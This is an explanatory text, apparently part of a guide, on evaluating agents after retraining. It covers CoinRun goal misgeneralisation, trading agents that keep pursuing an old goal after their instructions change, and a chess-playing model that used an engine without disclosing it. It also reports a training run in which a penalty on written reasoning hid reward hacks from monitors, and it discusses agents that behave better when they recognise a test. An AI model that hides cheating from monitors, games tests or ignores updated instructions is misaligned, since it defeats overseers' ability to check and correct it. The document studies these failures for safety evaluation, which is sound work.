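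### Comparing behaviour in the same situations

An evaluator can find where a policy has changed, which averages don't show, by starting the old and new versions from the same few hundred saved situations, such as a person stepping out of a doorway three metres ahead. People then judge the cases where the two act differently. For example, Shao and colleagues found that a computer-using agent avoided clicking on phishing websites before it retrained itself, but no longer did afterwards.

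An evaluator can't tell whether a change in policy is safe from its size alone. Robot A brakes earlier in almost every corridor, while Robot B may have changed only how it passes people, so A could easily be further from the original policy than B by KL divergence.

The comparison misses faults that the old and new policies share. If both drive too close to wheelchairs, the comparison shows no difference, so the evaluator also needs fixed limits. The new policy may also encounter situations that the old one never did, such as a crowded lobby at lunchtime, because it now finishes its morning round sooner. Some of the saved situations should therefore come from the new policy's runs.

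Returning the agent to its original environment misses different problems. In Coursey and colleagues' test of the two-legged runner, the robot has its intact body in the first, third, sixth and last of the eight stages, so an evaluator can check three times what it has kept. But returning an agent to its original environment can't reveal a habit that appears only on slippery tiles, or a wrong goal that the agent had all along but that made no difference in that environment.

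### Staying competent while pursuing the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration of this problem is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

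This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct and the agent earned little of it once the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues argue that it can be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets stuck.

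One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's route: that it is trying to reach some goal, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. If the agent's reward is low but the first explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. By this calculation, an agent in a small grid world that reliably walked to the goal's old position was more than 99.9% likely to be goal-directed, while one that got lost from a new starting point was about 7% likely to be. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, so evaluators need simpler tests.

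Good results in training don't show that an agent has learned the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that including a few training situations where the goals conflict may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in 1% of training situations. An agent with the wrong goal can lose at most 1 point in each of those, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible, and it would pass a release test that tolerated a 5% loss. If the goals conflict in 90% of situations after release, and the agent loses at least 0.8 each time, its average loss is at least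 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The number of such situations an agent needs in training varies between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins throughout the level. But in two of the three mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels separated the goals.

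Their remedy measures regret, the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's score, and makes the agent practise where regret is high. An evaluator could use the same kind of search to find test situations in which a robot has many more near-collisions than necessary. The search depends on knowing the best possible score. One version of the remedy had to estimate that score in the most complex maze, and did worse there than ordinary training.

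### Finding out what the agent pursues

The CoinRun agent might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall, since both goals fit its behaviour. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent also had a second network, called a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An evaluator relying on these estimates would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, so it is safer to test the behaviour itself.

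Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, turned such choices into a systematic test. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target for 3 million steps and then on another. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. They gave each object a score, so that

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

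Agents should choose an object over one that scores 2 points lower about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this.

In toy mazes, agents trained on one target and then another still tended to pursue features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. This matters when an evaluator compares an adapted agent with a newly trained control. A new robot trained only on slippery tiles has no earlier goals to keep, so it can't fully stand in for a robot that adapted to the tiles. Comparing the two helps show what the earlier training contributed.

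The same kind of test could reveal a weakness in robot A. Suppose the cleaners put yellow warning signs in the busiest polished corridors. A may have learned to slow down for the signs and not for the people, in which case its near-collision count would stay low only until somebody removed the signs. The evaluator can take the signs out of some busy corridors and put others in empty ones. If A slows down in the empty corridors with signs and speeds past people in the busy ones without them, it has learned the wrong cue.

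An agent that fails needs the same test again after retraining. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of CoinRun in which models learned to choose answers by their position. Further training without the position bias reversed the habit, but unevenly. All these tests are limited because an evaluator has to think of the alternative goal before testing for it.

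### Keeping some measurements out of training

The owner could subtract near-collisions from B's reward, and the results on the damaged robots suggest that this would help. But if the penalty comes from a distance sensor on the robot's front, B might learn to pass people on the sides the sensor doesn't cover. The owner therefore needs a second count that never affects training, perhaps from ceiling cameras. If the developers try 50 versions and keep the one with the best camera count, they are also optimising for that count, only more slowly. The count also includes only what somebody chose to measure, so it may not reveal that a robot parks in front of fire exits.

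Google reported a case where a measurement lost its value in this way. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

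| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had probably increased, but a developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

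In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the numbers may not carry over. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reasoning that is left alone can still be incomplete. More than a tenth of the hacks went unmentioned even at the start. Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was very good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. An evaluator should check the finished work as well as the reasoning.

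### When the rule is unclear or has changed

An evaluator can't call a model's behavior a violation without a clear limit on what the model may do. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against the best programs. The model used an available chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, and added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. The model then played five games without the engine and lost.

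That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although five games are too few to show that the model would rarely use the engine under the new definition. The ambiguity may explain why the model used the engine in the first 20 games, but it is a weaker excuse for not disclosing this in any of its final answers.

Rules can also change for good reasons, and then an agent that stays the same is at fault. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that managed a portfolio of shares. The instructions were to maximise profit for 15 steps, and then to achieve the lowest emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting. An evaluator who measured only how much each model's behaviour changed would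 have rated the two models that ignored their new instructions as the most stable.

Menon and colleagues measure drift from the current goal instead:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that conflict with it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its money in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. After a change of goal, some models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. An evaluator who checked only their new purchases would have missed this failure. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the instructions said that the budget included shares it already owned.

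The agent's history also matters, because a test that starts with an empty history can miss drift that a deployed agent would pick up from its records. In *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the trading test, every model drifted from its goal under pressure. The newer models in Menon and colleagues' experiments resisted the same pressure for 30 steps. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over from an older model that had already drifted.

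Following the instructions can also cause harm. In another of their tests, a model was told to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while messages urged it to consider who was most seriously ill. A model that treated the sickest patients first would count as drifting, because the score measures departure from the instructions rather than harm.

Someone with authority over the agent therefore has to restate the limits, with a date, whenever they change, so that the evaluator can judge each action by the limits in force at the time. If the owner lowers the near-collision limit from 5 to 1 per 1,000 because a clinic has moved into the building, robot A now fails with its rate of 2 per 1,000 and needs further training, even though it hasn't drifted.

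### When the agent recognises a test

All this evidence is weaker if the agent behaves better during tests. Suppose an agent recognises a share q of its tests and commits no violations in those. If its violation rate in ordinary use is v, then

violation rate in tests = (1 − q) × v

If an agent recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves only in the rest, a measured rate of 2 per 1,000 would mean 10 per 1,000 in ordinary use. Google's report also covers deliberate underperformance, which would make a model look less capable than it is.

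An agent can learn to behave this way without planning to deceive. If robot B loses points for near-collisions only while a supervisor walks behind it, it may learn to slow down for supervisors. This is the same mistake as slowing down for yellow signs, and the evaluator can test for it the same way, by comparing the robot's behavior in the same corridor at the same hour with and without a supervisor. For an office assistant, the evaluator could compare how it handles obviously artificial requests and copies of real ones, or compare its test results with records of ordinary use.

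If the rates differ, the evaluator should rely on the results from ordinary use. If they are the same, the supervisor makes no difference, but the robot may still respond to some other sign of a test. Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hoang told the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and it still used the chess engine.

### Accept, reject, or collect more evidence

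An evaluator who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will sometimes have to guess. The following procedure allows a third answer.

1. Before the agent starts learning, the owner sets the highest acceptable violation rates, the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable loss in the old environment. There are separate limits for violations during and after adjustment.
2. The evaluator chooses the tests and the number of trials, and keeps at least one measurement out of training.
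3. The evaluator tests the adapted agent in the new and old environments, alongside a frozen copy. The tests include saved situations, situations that separate the intended goal from likely substitutes, and a comparison with ordinary use.
4. For each violation rate, the evaluator calculates a lower and an upper 95% bound.
5. The evaluator chooses one of three decisions.

| Decision | When it applies |
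|---|---|
| Reject | A lower bound is above its limit, the agent breaks a rule that allows no exceptions, it clearly pursues the wrong goal, or its performance is clearly too low |
| Accept | Every upper bound is below its limit, performance is high enough, and the agent has passed all the planned tests |
| Not enough evidence | Anything else |

Suppose now that each robot has made only 1,000 deliveries on slippery tiles, which takes a little over a day. B's 11 near-collisions give a lower bound of about 6.2 per 1,000. This is above the limit of 5, so the evaluator rejects B. A's 2 near-collisions give an upper bound of about 6.3, so there isn't enough evidence to accept A, even though its measured rate is well below the limit. With 4 near-collisions in 2,000 deliveries, the upper bound would be about 4.6, and A would meet this limit. (An evaluator who plans to check repeatedly needs a sequential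 test.)

The procedure accepts an agent only if it passes the test for every limit, so an agent that truly exceeds a limit has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, however many limits there are. But a safe agent can fail a test through bad luck, and with five limits its chance of rejection could be up to 25%. A second round of tests is therefore worthwhile before the owner discards a useful update.

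The owner also needs a plan for a verdict of "not enough evidence", because parcels still have to be delivered. The frozen copy is not a safe fallback, since it has 6 near-collisions per 1,000 on the polished floor. The owner could instead let A work at a lower top speed, or only when the corridors are quiet, until it has made enough deliveries to be judged. This arrangement needs an end date, or A may stay in service for months without ever passing.

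If A passes the test, the decision applies only to the version the evaluator tested. The new robots had the same reward as A and settled at 12 near-collisions per 1,000, so A might learn to pass people closely the following week. The owner could switch off A's learning for now, or add a penalty for near-collisions and test A again.
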